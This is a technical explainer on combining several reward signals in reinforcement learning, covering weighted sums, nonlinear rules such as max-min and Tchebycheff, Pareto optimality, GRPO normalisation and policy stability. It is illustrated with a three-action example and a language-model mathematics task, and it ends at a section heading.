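# Combining several rewards into one in reinforcement learning, and how the combining rule affects policy stability

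## Several rewards and one policy: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring what it does. The system, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Most standard algorithms assume a single reward, but many tasks have several goals, so someone has to decide how to combine the rewards for those goals into one number.

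A developer training a language model to solve mathematics problems might want correct answers, short answers, and answers in a fixed format that a program can read. Each response then gets three scores: 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a small bonus for the right format, and a penalty that grows with length. These separate scores, before they are combined, are called component rewards. The training algorithm needs a single number to determine how much more or less likely to make each response. That number has to rank a correct, badly formatted, 900-word response above or below one that is wrong, well formatted and short. Adding the three scores is a common way to combine them, but other rules would rank some responses differently and so train a different model.

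Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the field that studies such problems, is older than today's language models. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives examples such as a traffic system that should keep delays low and throughput high. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir whose operators want electricity, water for irrigation and no floods.

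### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For a language model, *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one randomises.

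The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one episode, that is, one run from start to finish:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. The value of a policy is its average return.

To find the best policy, algorithms commonly work with the optimal action-value function, Q*. For a state s and an action a, Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a now and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

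$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the next state. With γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution. An algorithm that knows the rewards and transition probabilities can approach that solution by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. An optimal policy picks, in each state, an action with the highest Q*. With one reward and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that ignores history is always optimal. Roijers and colleagues build much of their survey on this classical theorem. Several rewards can break the guarantee, as a small example below shows.

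The recursion works because the return is a sum, which splits into the immediate reward and the later ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. When several rewards are combined in a weighted sum, doubling all of them still leaves that set unchanged, but doubling only the format bonus changes the problem.

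### Rewards as vectors

With n objectives, each step yields a vector of n rewards, one per objective. A policy's value vector lists its expected return for each objective. One policy may have a higher value for correctness and another a higher value for brevity, in which case the value vectors alone don't determine which policy is better. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is generally no policy that is best on every objective at once.

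Two policies are still easy to compare when one Pareto dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all such policies form the Pareto front. Any sensible combining rule should choose from the front. The front doesn't show which objectives matter more, so choosing a point on it requires a separate judgement.

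A scalarisation supplies it. This is any rule that turns a vector of rewards or returns into one number to be maximised. The simplest multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(\mathbf{v}) = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

Roijers and colleagues reserve "scalarization function" for a rule that acts on the value vector, while Hayes and colleagues prefer "utility function" because the number it produces should reflect what the user wants. The four broad families of combining rule are weighted sums, nonlinear functions, constraints and priorities, and separate normalisation.

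Some multi-objective methods do not fix the combining rule before training. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) distinguishes problems by whether the user's preferences are known in advance. If they are, one policy is enough; if not, the algorithm looks for a varied set of Pareto optimal policies, and the user chooses among them afterwards. A developer who trains one language model on one combined score is using the first approach, perhaps without having thought hard about the preferences.

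### A choice among three options

A very small problem is enough to show most of what the combining rule does. An agent makes a single choice among three actions and then stops. There are two objectives, and the actions earn these reward vectors:

| Action | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

For the mathematics model, suppose objective 1 is correctness and objective 2 is brevity. Then A is a thorough, correct essay, B is a one-word guess, and C is an answer of middling quality and length.

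If the agent must always pick the same action, all three actions are Pareto optimal. C is worse than A on the first objective but better on the second, and the reverse is true for B. If the agent can randomise, it can choose A or B with equal probability, which gives the value vector (5, 5) and is better than C on both objectives. More generally, choosing A with probability p and B otherwise gives (10p, 10 − 10p), which dominates C for every p from 0.4 to 0.6.

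So whether C is Pareto optimal depends on which policies the agent may use. Grand-Clément therefore defines Pareto optimality within a class of policies. He also proves that when the objectives share the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards, the value vectors that policies can reach are exactly the weighted averages of those that deterministic policies reach. In this example, they fill the triangle with corners A, B and C. The front is the edge from A to B, where the two values add up to 10. C's values add up to 8, so it lies below the front.

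The example's structure comes from White (1982). Roijers and colleagues adapt it with the reward vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) and a choice that repeats forever. In this repeated version the agent does not need to randomize, because alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking the third when γ is above 0.5. To alternate, the agent must remember which action it took last, so the best deterministic policy may depend on more than the current state.

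Randomising is sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a clinic, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate however good the average results are. If randomising is ruled out, C is back on the front, and the rule for combining the objectives determines whether it is chosen.

### Averaging before or after combining

The value vector of the mix of A and B, (5, 5), is an average over episodes that each produce either (10, 0) or (0, 10). A scalarisation can act on this average or on each episode separately, and the two can give different results.

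**G** is the vector of returns in one episode, and u is the scalarisation. The utility of the expected return, u(E[**G**]), is called scalarised expected returns (SER). It averages the returns over episodes, then combines the averages. The expected utility of the return, E[u(**G**)], is usually called expected scalarised returns (ESR). It combines the returns within each episode, then averages the results over episodes.

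Let u be the minimum, so that a policy is only as good as its worst objective:

| Policy | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix of A and B | min(5, 5) = 5 | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 |
| Always C | min(4, 4) = 4 | 4 |

The even mix is the best policy under the first criterion but ties for worst under the second. C is best under the second because any probability the agent moves from C to A or B goes to an episode worth nothing.

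The two criteria agree when the rewards are combined by a weighted sum. With equal weights of ½, the mix scores 5 and C scores 4 under both criteria, because averaging and adding can be done in either order. Hayes and colleagues state more generally that the two criteria lead to the same policies for a linear utility but can lead to very different policies for a nonlinear one. The minimum is a concave function, and for any concave function the expected utility can never exceed the utility of the expected return. A developer who looks only at averages will therefore tend to overrate a policy that is lopsided in every episode.

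The right criterion depends on who is affected by the outcome and how often. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a relaxed employer and can make up for a late morning with an early one, so only the average matters. The other pays a fine for each late arrival, so every trip has to go well on its own. Their survey recommends combining the averages when the policy will run many times and its returns accumulate, and *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats this advice. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), combining the averages is more common in single-agent work, while the literature on multi-objective games mostly combines the returns within each episode.

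Although a language model runs many times, each user normally reads one response, so an average over responses can be a poor guide to how well users are served. If half the users get an endless essay and the other half get a one-word guess, the average length can look reasonable while both groups get a bad response. Developers commonly compute one combined score per response and train on the average of those scores. The rewards are then combined before averaging, so by default training optimises the expected utility of the return. A limit on the mean length of all responses, by contrast, applies after averaging.

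### How the number changes the policy

Training algorithms usually convert the combined reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an action or response scored than the policy's average from the same starting point. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where both values refer to the current policy. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it, with the size of the update proportional to the advantage.

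Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates advantages without training a separate network to predict values. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage relative to the group by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward. The original form also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

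An entropy bonus rewards a policy for being unpredictable. Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and greatest when it spreads probability evenly across actions, so the bonus keeps the policy from always choosing the action that currently scores best.

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the form that Xu gives, each step's reward R becomes

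$$R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s)}$$

where π is the policy in training, π_base the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. Part of its purpose is to stop a model from forgetting the language skills it already has while it chases the reward.

### The effective reward

These steps can change how strongly each reward in the developer's formula affects the policy. Suppose that the combined reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for a short one, and that GRPO samples four responses per prompt. On a hard prompt, two responses are correct and none is short. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. On an easy prompt, all four responses are correct and two are short. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages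 are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Brevity therefore affects the policy as strongly on the easy prompt as correctness does on the hard one, even though the formula gives brevity a tenth of the weight.

The effective reward is the single signal that training in effect maximises, after all weights, transformations and normalisations. Xu uses the term in a narrower sense, for a weighted sum whose weights depend on the state:

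$$R_{\text{eff}}(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s)\, R_k(s,a)$$

The weights vary continuously with the state and add up to 1. They represent how relevant each reward is in a given context. For example, a request for a proof might put nearly all the weight on the mathematics reward. This is a modelling assumption. Xu takes the weights as given, and says that the match between the resulting optimal policy and the one that training aims for depends on how well the weights fit. Here, the term also covers nonlinear rules and normalisation.

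### Two kinds of stability

People call a training method "unstable" for two different reasons. Training stability means that a run improves without collapse or oscillation. Policy stability means that a small change in the rewards or weights causes only a small change in the resulting policy. Xu studies policy stability as the continuity of the map from a reward function to an optimal policy.

Training stability and policy stability can fail separately. Two runs might differ only in a length penalty that is slightly higher in one. Both reward curves rise smoothly, but one trained model shows its working and the other gives only a number. Training was stable in both runs, but the policy was unstable because a small change in the reward changed the behavior so much. Conversely, a run with too large a step size can collapse even on a task with one clearly best policy, which would stay best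 after any small change in the reward. A smooth run is therefore no evidence that the policy is stable, and a collapsed run is only weak evidence about whether it is.

A jump in the policy can matter even if the reward stays high. Xu argues that it hardly matters in Go, because a win counts the same whichever moves produced it. But a language model's output is itself the product, and users notice when its tone or format changes, even if the score does not.

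"A small change" can also mean several things. A component reward can change, as when a grader misreads some correctly formatted answers, or a weight can change, as when a developer raises the brevity bonus from 0.10 to 0.12. The training data can also change, which is easy to overlook because nobody has edited the reward. In Xu's multi-task objective, each class of prompts has its own reward, multiplied by that class's share of the prompts. Raising coding prompts from 30% to 40% of the data therefore multiplies the coding reward's contribution by four thirds, much as a larger weight would. Xu's analysis changes the component rewards and holds the weights fixed, and he notes that weights that respond to the rewards would need a fuller treatment.

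## The case for a weighted sum

A weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, is the simplest combining rule and the usual default. The best reason to use it is that it turns a problem with several rewards into an ordinary problem with one. For any policy π and weights w₁ to wₙ,

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_i w_i V_i^\pi &= \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\\ &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

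The second line is the value of π under a single reward, the weighted sum of the components. That reward depends only on the current state and action, so the weighted problem is a Markov decision process and the standard theory applies. The Bellman equation has exactly one solution, some deterministic policy is optimal, and any algorithm proven to converge with one reward also converges here.

Grand-Clément gives the same derivation, which requires the objectives to share a discount factor and transition probabilities. Without a shared discount factor, there is no common γ to factor out. When the transitions differ between objectives, he reports, maximising even the plain average of two returns is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. Language models always meet the condition on transitions, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, regardless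 of how the text is scored.

For a fixed policy, the weighted component values add up to the combined value, and so do the weighted advantages. A developer can therefore log each component during training and see which one contributes most to an update. The best achievable values don't add up this way, so summing the scores of two specialists, each trained on one reward, can overstate what a single policy can do. In the three-action example from the previous section, where A earns (10, 0), B earns (0, 10) and C earns (4, 4), the best score on each objective is 10. With weights of ½ and ½, the weighted sum of those best scores is 10, but no policy gets a combined score above 5.

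### Why every Pareto optimal policy has a weight

A weighted sum is easy to optimize, and if stochastic policies are allowed, varying its weights yields all of the good policies. The reasons are mostly geometric.

Given two policies with value vectors **v** and **v′**, an agent can toss a biased coin at the start of each episode to choose which one to follow. The average result is a point on the line segment between **v** and **v′**, and the coin's bias determines which point. The set of achievable value vectors therefore contains the whole segment between any two of its members, meaning it is convex.

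The coin toss requires the agent to remember the result for the rest of the episode. Grand-Clément shows that a policy without this memory can achieve the same values. A policy's discounted frequencies measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each objective's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward, so the value vector is a linear function of the frequencies. The frequencies that policies can produce form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and the corners belong to deterministic policies. Because a linear function maps a polytope to a polytope, the achievable value vectors also form one. A policy that randomises afresh in each state can reach every point in this set. Qiu and colleagues credit the convexity result to Lu, Herman and Yu, and prove the stronger claim that the set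 is a polytope.

Now take a Pareto optimal value vector **v**. The vectors that beat **v** on every objective form a convex region above and to the right of it, and none of them is achievable, or **v** would not be Pareto optimal. Since the achievable set is also convex and doesn't overlap this region, a flat boundary separates the two. The direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the weights, and no achievable vector has a higher weighted sum than **v**. None of the weights can be negative, because increasing that objective enough would then move a vector that beats **v** across the boundary.

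This argument allows some weights to be zero. Grand-Clément uses the flat sides of the polytope to get strictly positive weights. He maximises the plain sum of the objectives, subject to doing at least as well as **v** on each. Only **v** satisfies these constraints, because it is Pareto optimal. Linear programming then gives each constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and **v** maximises the weighted sum with weights 1 + λ, which are all positive. This can fail if the achievable set has curved sides. If the set were a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the point (1, 0) would be Pareto optimal, but only the weights (1, 0) would select it.

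The converse holds for any class of policies. If every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum.

### Zero weights and ties

If an objective has a weight of zero, the policy that maximises the weighted sum is guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is strictly better on every objective. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which one action earns (0.8, 0.2) and another earns (0.8, 0.7). If all the weight is on the first objective, the two actions tie, even though the second is better. Any goal left out of the formula also has a weight of zero, so if format was never scored, a badly formatted correct answer earns the same reward as a well-formatted one.

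Ties cause trouble with positive weights too. Let w be the weight on objective 1 and 1 − w the weight on objective 2. The three actions then score as follows:

| w | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | B |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A, B or any mix of them |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | A |

The even mix, with value vector (5, 5), is Pareto optimal, so by the theorem it maximizes the weighted sum for some weight. That weight is 0.5, but A, B and every other mix of the two tie with it there, so a developer who wants the even mix can set the right weight and still get any policy on the front. The best policy also switches abruptly around 0.5, from B alone at 0.49 to A alone at 0.51.

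Qiu and colleagues describe this as a lack of control. When several Pareto optimal value vectors lie on one flat piece of the front, they all maximise the same weighted sum, so a learner would have to find every maximiser to recover them. Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer a nonlinear rule. The limitation is serious in practice because, with finitely many states and actions, the front consists entirely of corners and flat pieces. Every point on the front is optimal for some weight vector, but only a corner can be the unique optimum. A sweep over randomly chosen weights will therefore almost always return corners, which correspond to deterministic policies, and almost never the mixes between them.

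### The objection from concave regions

In 2008, Vamplew and colleagues made the best-known objection to weighted sums. If policies must be deterministic, the achievable value vectors are separate points, and the Pareto front they form can have concave regions. No choice of weights makes a point in such a region maximize the weighted sum.

C is such a point. To be chosen over A, it needs 4 ≥ 10w, so w can be at most 0.4. To be chosen over B, it needs 4 ≥ 10(1 − w), so w must be at least 0.6. No weight meets both conditions. C would lose even if it earned (4.9, 4.9), and at (5.1, 5.1) it would win only for weights between 0.49 and 0.51. A developer who slowly raised the mathematics model's brevity weight would see it switch from thorough essays to one-word guesses without ever giving the middling answer. More tuning would not help, because the problem is the weighted sum itself.

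The usual reply is that a weighted sum can miss C without loss, because an even mix of A and B beats C on both objectives. A result in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) strengthens this reply. It covers nonlinear rules that act on long-run average costs and always rank a lower cost on one objective as better when the others stay the same. For any such rule, the best policy is Pareto optimal and amounts to a mix of at most K deterministic Pareto optimal policies, where K is the number of objectives. By the argument above, that policy is also among the maximisers of some weighted sum with positive weights. So a nonlinear rule of this kind doesn't reach any part of the front that weighted sums miss, but it does select a particular mix.

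However, the reply works only for averages. If each episode has to be balanced, C is better than any mix of A and B, as in the earlier example with the minimum. No choice of weights selects C, and mixing the policies that weighted sums select doesn't produce it either. Choosing C lowers the average value on each objective by one point compared with the even mix. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the people affected care about consistency.

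Writers often repeat the objection without saying when it applies. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that weighted sums are limited to the convex regions of the front. With shared transitions and unrestricted stochastic policies, the front has no other regions. Policies may still be restricted in practice, because a neural network can represent only some of them. A robot controller that outputs a bell curve over steering angles can't put half its probability on hard left and half on hard right. A language model gives every token its own probability, so it can, in principle, mix an essay and a one-word answer at the first token where they differ.

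Ambadkar and colleagues nonetheless keep linear weights, and they attribute part of the poor coverage in earlier work to the training process. They study networks that take the weights as an input, so that one policy can serve many preferences. Across their continuous-control benchmarks, the gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. Adding the objectives before the update reduced the total size of the advantages by 60 to 65 percent. Their method, D³PO, uses the clipping step of Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how far one update can move the policy. It applies this step to each objective separately before multiplying by the weights. It also adds a penalty that pushes the network to behave differently when the weights differ. They report broader and better fronts than previous methods on the available benchmarks, with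 up to nine objectives.

These results suggest that a patchy Pareto front can come from bad optimisation rather than from the weighted sum. They don't show that the weighted sum was discarding useful information. If an action's advantage is +1 on one objective and −1 on an equally weighted one, the correct combined advantage under the developer's weights is zero. D³PO also isn't a pure test of linear weights, because it normalises and clips each objective separately, and both operations are nonlinear. The D³PO paper describes the clipping as a nonlinearity that the method relies on.

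### Keeping a policy for every weight

A developer who doesn't yet know the weights can prepare for all of them with a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains, for every choice of weights, at least one that maximises the weighted sum. In the three-action example, A and B are enough. C isn't in the set, and neither are the mixes, because at the only weight where a mix is optimal, A and B are just as good.

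The weighted score of a deterministic policy is a straight line when plotted against w. A's line rises from 0 to 10, B's falls from 10 to 0, and C's is flat at 4. The best achievable score follows whichever line is highest, so it falls from 10 to 5 and rises again, with a kink at 0.5. C's line is always below it. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, the best weighted value is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. Because this function is continuous, a small change in the weights can't make the best score jump, even when it switches the best policy. This is one reason a developer who watches only the score may not notice the switch.

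Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must balance travel time against pollution. If the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, the right weight also changes daily, and computing a new policy each morning may take too long. A coverage set takes more computation than one policy, but the operator computes it once, in advance, and then looks up the best policy for each day's price.

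Their survey also covers cases in which nobody can state the weights, perhaps because a new train line would spoil a view or because a committee disagrees. Setting weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, and people often find it easier to choose between actual alternatives. This seems a stronger practical objection to the weighted sum than the one about concave regions, since it applies even when there are none. Weights are harder still to choose when the rewards have different scales. If correctness is worth 0 or 1 and the length penalty is the raw word count, a weight of 0.01 on length sounds negligible, yet it takes 9 points off a 900-word answer.

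When the weights are known, Roijers and colleagues argue for special multi-objective methods only if the combining rule is nonlinear, because the combined return may then no longer be a sum over time steps. They raise no similar objection to a weighted sum whose weights the developer has already chosen.

A coverage set may list only deterministic policies, so someone who wants a particular mix also needs the flat pieces of the front between them. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show how to find the whole front without sampling weights. Their main result is that neighbouring corners of the front almost always correspond to deterministic policies that differ in just one state. With 5 states and 5 actions there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but only 20 of them differ from a given policy in just one state.

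The algorithm finds a first corner of the front using one weighted sum with any positive weights. It then evaluates all the policies that differ from that corner's policy in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and finds the flat pieces of the front that meet at the corner. It adds the other corners of those pieces to a queue and repeats the search from each until the queue is empty. The search runs once for each corner.

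With two objectives, the flat pieces are straight lines between adjacent corners. With three or more, a list of corners doesn't directly show which of them belong to the same piece, and sampled weights almost never land on the exact values that would reveal it. The method's main gain over older ones, which returned only the corners, is that it identifies these pieces. It assumes a finite problem with known transition probabilities, in which every state has some chance of being the starting state, so it isn't a practical procedure for language models, whose states are all possible texts. It does show that the front has a simple structure and that weighted sums can be used to explore it.

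### Weights that depend on the state

A fixed weight on length penalizes each extra word by the same amount in a proof as in a greeting. Xu's effective reward avoids this by letting each weight w_k(s) vary with the state s. The combined reward still depends only on the current state and action, so it too is an ordinary Markov reward, and the standard algorithms and guarantees still apply.

Each class's share of the training prompts, p_k, also acts as a weight. Xu notes that if every class draws on the same distribution of prompts, the training objective is exactly a weighted sum with constant weights w_k = p_k.

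For a language model, suitable weights can reproduce the objective exactly even when the classes draw on different prompts, because the state always includes the prompt. Let D_k(x) be the probability of prompt x within class k. Grouping the objective by prompt gives the weights

$$w_k(x) = \frac{p_k D_k(x)}{\sum_j p_j D_j(x)}$$

This is the probability that a prompt x in the training data came from class k. Suppose safety prompts are 20% of the data and general prompts 80%, and a question about opening a lock is twice as common among the safety prompts. The safety reward then has a weight of one third on that question. If the developer raises the safety share to 40%, the weight becomes four sevenths, which could be enough to make the policy refuse instead of answering. A request for a sonnet that appears only among the general prompts keeps a weight of 1 on the general reward, whatever the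 proportions. So if a policy could treat every prompt separately, the data mix would matter only for prompts that appear in more than one class. Real networks share parameters between prompts, so the mix can affect other prompts too.

Variable weights still don't favour C, because the effective reward at any one state is a weighted sum and C loses for every choice of weights. But they do let a model mix essays and one-word answers without randomising. It could give essays to people who ask for proofs and one-word answers to people who ask for a date. The averages could be the same as with a coin toss, but each person would get the more suitable response.

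Weights that vary by prompt don't guarantee that a policy's average rewards are Pareto optimal. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On a proof request the model can earn (1, 0) or (0, 10) for correctness and brevity, and on a chat message it can earn (10, 0) or (0, 1). With 95% of the weight on correctness for the proof and 95% on brevity for the chat, the best choices are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average (0.5, 0.5). The opposite choices average (5, 5). The lower averages are a real loss if the weights are only a rough guess at what each context calls for. They are not a failure if the weights reflect what people want from each kind of prompt, because the averages also count brevity on proofs, where nobody asked for it.

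Xu holds the weights fixed to keep the analysis tractable. If they depended on the policy, the reward in the Bellman equation would shift as the policy learned, and the problem would no longer be a standard Markov decision process. Xu also proves that small changes in the components cause only small changes in the effective reward. This proof would fail if the weights depended on the rewards, because a small change in one component could alter the weights on all the others. Constant data proportions satisfy the assumption, as does a separate prompt classifier that is no longer being trained. GRPO's division by the standard deviation violates it, because a change to the length penalty also changes the spread of the group's scores and therefore the effective weight on correctness.

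## The case for a nonlinear combination

A weighted sum trades objectives at a fixed rate. With equal weights on correctness and brevity, a point gained on brevity makes up for a point lost on correctness, whether the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Advocates of nonlinear rules want the rate to depend on how well the policy already does on each objective, so that a gain counts for more on objectives where the policy is weak.

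*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues for a nonlinear combination on grounds of fairness. A developer who sets weights does not directly control the individual returns. One return can end up very low even when the weights look sensible, because the result depends on the shape of the achievable set, which nobody knows in advance. In the running example, where A earns (10, 0), B earns (0, 10) and C earns (4, 4), equal weights can produce a model that writes only essays and scores nothing for brevity.

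### Ways to define balance

The max-min rule judges a policy by its worst objective alone:

$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i^\pi$$

As before, the even mix of A and B scores 5, ahead of C with 4.

A concave welfare function is less extreme. The name comes from economics, where the components are the well-being of different people. A common choice is the sum of logarithms:

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i \log V_i^\pi$$

In a sum of logarithms, raising an objective from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising it from 5 to 10, so returns diminish as an objective improves. The values have to be positive, and an objective close to zero pulls the sum towards minus infinity. Maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the product of the values, which is 25 for the even mix, 16 for C and 0 for A or B.

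The Tchebycheff rule (also spelled Chebyshev) measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point. Let V*ᵢ be the best value that any policy achieves on objective i. Qiu and colleagues define the loss of a policy as its largest weighted shortfall:

$$\text{TCH}_\lambda(\pi) = \max_i \lambda_i\left(V_i^* + \iota - V_i^\pi\right)$$

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and ι is a small positive constant that keeps every shortfall above zero. The best policy has the smallest loss. In the example the ideal point is (10, 10), which no policy reaches. With equal weights of ½, and ignoring ι, the losses are:

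| Policy | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 10 | 0 and 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| C | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| Even mix of A and B | 5 and 5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the agent can randomise, the even mix is clearly best, whereas under a weighted sum it could only tie. If the agent has to pick one action, C is best, which no linear weights could achieve.

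The max-min rule ranks these four policies in the same order, but only because both objectives have the same best value. Suppose B earned (0, 2) instead of (0, 10), and the agent could mix only A and B:

| Rule | Probability of A | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | (10, 0) |
| Tchebycheff, equal weights | 5/6 | (8.3, 0.3) |
| Sum of logarithms | 1/2 | (5, 1) |
| Max-min | 1/6 | (1.7, 1.7) |

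The nonlinear rules all favour balance, but they define it differently. Max-min equalises the raw scores, which here means giving up most of the correctness to gain a little brevity. The Tchebycheff rule equalises the shortfalls. Both depend on the units of the rewards, so a developer who chooses either one because linear weights are hard to set still has to decide how the scales of the rewards compare. The sum of logarithms gives the same answer whatever the units, because multiplying one reward by a constant only adds a constant to the total.

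### Control over the compromise

When policies can randomise, weighted sums already reach the whole Pareto front, so the stronger argument for the Tchebycheff rule is that it gives finer control over which point the agent reaches. Suppose objective 1 has weight w, objective 2 has weight 1 − w, and the agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. The weighted shortfalls are w(10 − 10p) and (1 − w)10p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = w. A weight of 0.7 therefore gives the value vector (7, 3), and every other weight gives its own point on the front. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the probability of A by two percentage points, while the same change under a weighted sum switches the policy from B to A.

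Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every Pareto optimal policy, there is a choice of Tchebycheff weights for which every solution has the same value vector as that policy. An algorithm that finds any one of these solutions therefore achieves the intended compromise between the rewards.

When policies have to be deterministic, nonlinear rules also reach policies that weighted sums miss. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a benchmark in which a submarine hunts for treasure and loses points for time. Ten deterministic policies are Pareto optimal, but only four can score highest under a weighted sum. In the three-action example, the Tchebycheff rule selects C for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. This adds a middle option, but the policy still changes abruptly, from B to C at 0.375 and from C to A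 at 0.625.

The Tchebycheff rule also has a weakness, since improving an objective other than the worst one may not lower the loss. For example, the earlier actions that earn (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) both have a loss of 0.09 when ι = 0.1 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, although the second action is plainly better. Qiu and colleagues show that positive weights guarantee only weak Pareto optimality, unless the solution is unique.

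The smooth Tchebycheff rule replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp function:

$$\text{STCH}_\lambda^\mu(\pi) = \mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i(V_i^* + \iota - V_i^\pi)}{\mu}\right)$$

Every objective now affects the loss, so minimizing it selects the better of those two actions. The smoothing parameter μ determines how closely the smooth loss follows the maximum. With m objectives, the smooth loss exceeds the original by at most μ log m.

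Too much smoothing brings back the limits of the weighted sum. With equal weights, C has a lower loss than A at μ = 1 (3.69 against 5.01) but a higher loss at μ = 10 (9.93 against 9.74). The order changes at about μ = 6, because for large μ the formula is close to a constant plus the average of the weighted shortfalls, and A's average is lower. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' proof that any positive μ yields the whole front for stochastic policies, but that μ has to be small enough for deterministic ones.

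### Why the Bellman equation fails

Unlike a return, a nonlinear utility can't be split into an immediate part and a later part. For example, if the utility is the minimum of a vector's components, the reward vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have a utility of 0, but their sum, (4, 4), has a utility of 4. An agent that added up the utilities of its steps would get 0 instead of 4.

With a nonlinear combination, the agent may need to remember which rewards it has already collected. Suppose the environment first gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, then moves to a single state where the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If each episode has to be balanced, we can define its utility as the smaller of its two reward totals. The agent should then choose the reward it did not get before, which gives (4, 4) and a utility of 4 every time. A policy that depends only on the current state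 gets all its reward on one objective in half of its episodes, so its expected utility is 2.

Algorithms can restore the missing information by enlarging the state. Vamplew and colleagues describe a form of Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from experience. Their version includes the vector of rewards collected so far in the state. To choose an action, the agent adds that vector to the discounted estimate of future rewards and applies the utility to the total. They note that the state must also record the time step, which earlier descriptions of the method left out. Two routes can reach the same place with the same reward after different numbers of steps, and discounting then weights future rewards differently.

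With a nonlinear combination, the best policy may also have to be random. The even mix is an example of this when the utility is applied to average returns. With a single reward, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic.

These problems are milder for a language model that receives its scores only when a response is complete. A developer can apply the minimum, or any other function, to those scores and use the result as a single final reward. The state contains the whole text, so the ordinary Bellman equation holds for this reward. The problems return when the developer applies the function to averages over many responses, such as by taking the lower of mean correctness and mean brevity.

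### Value function interference

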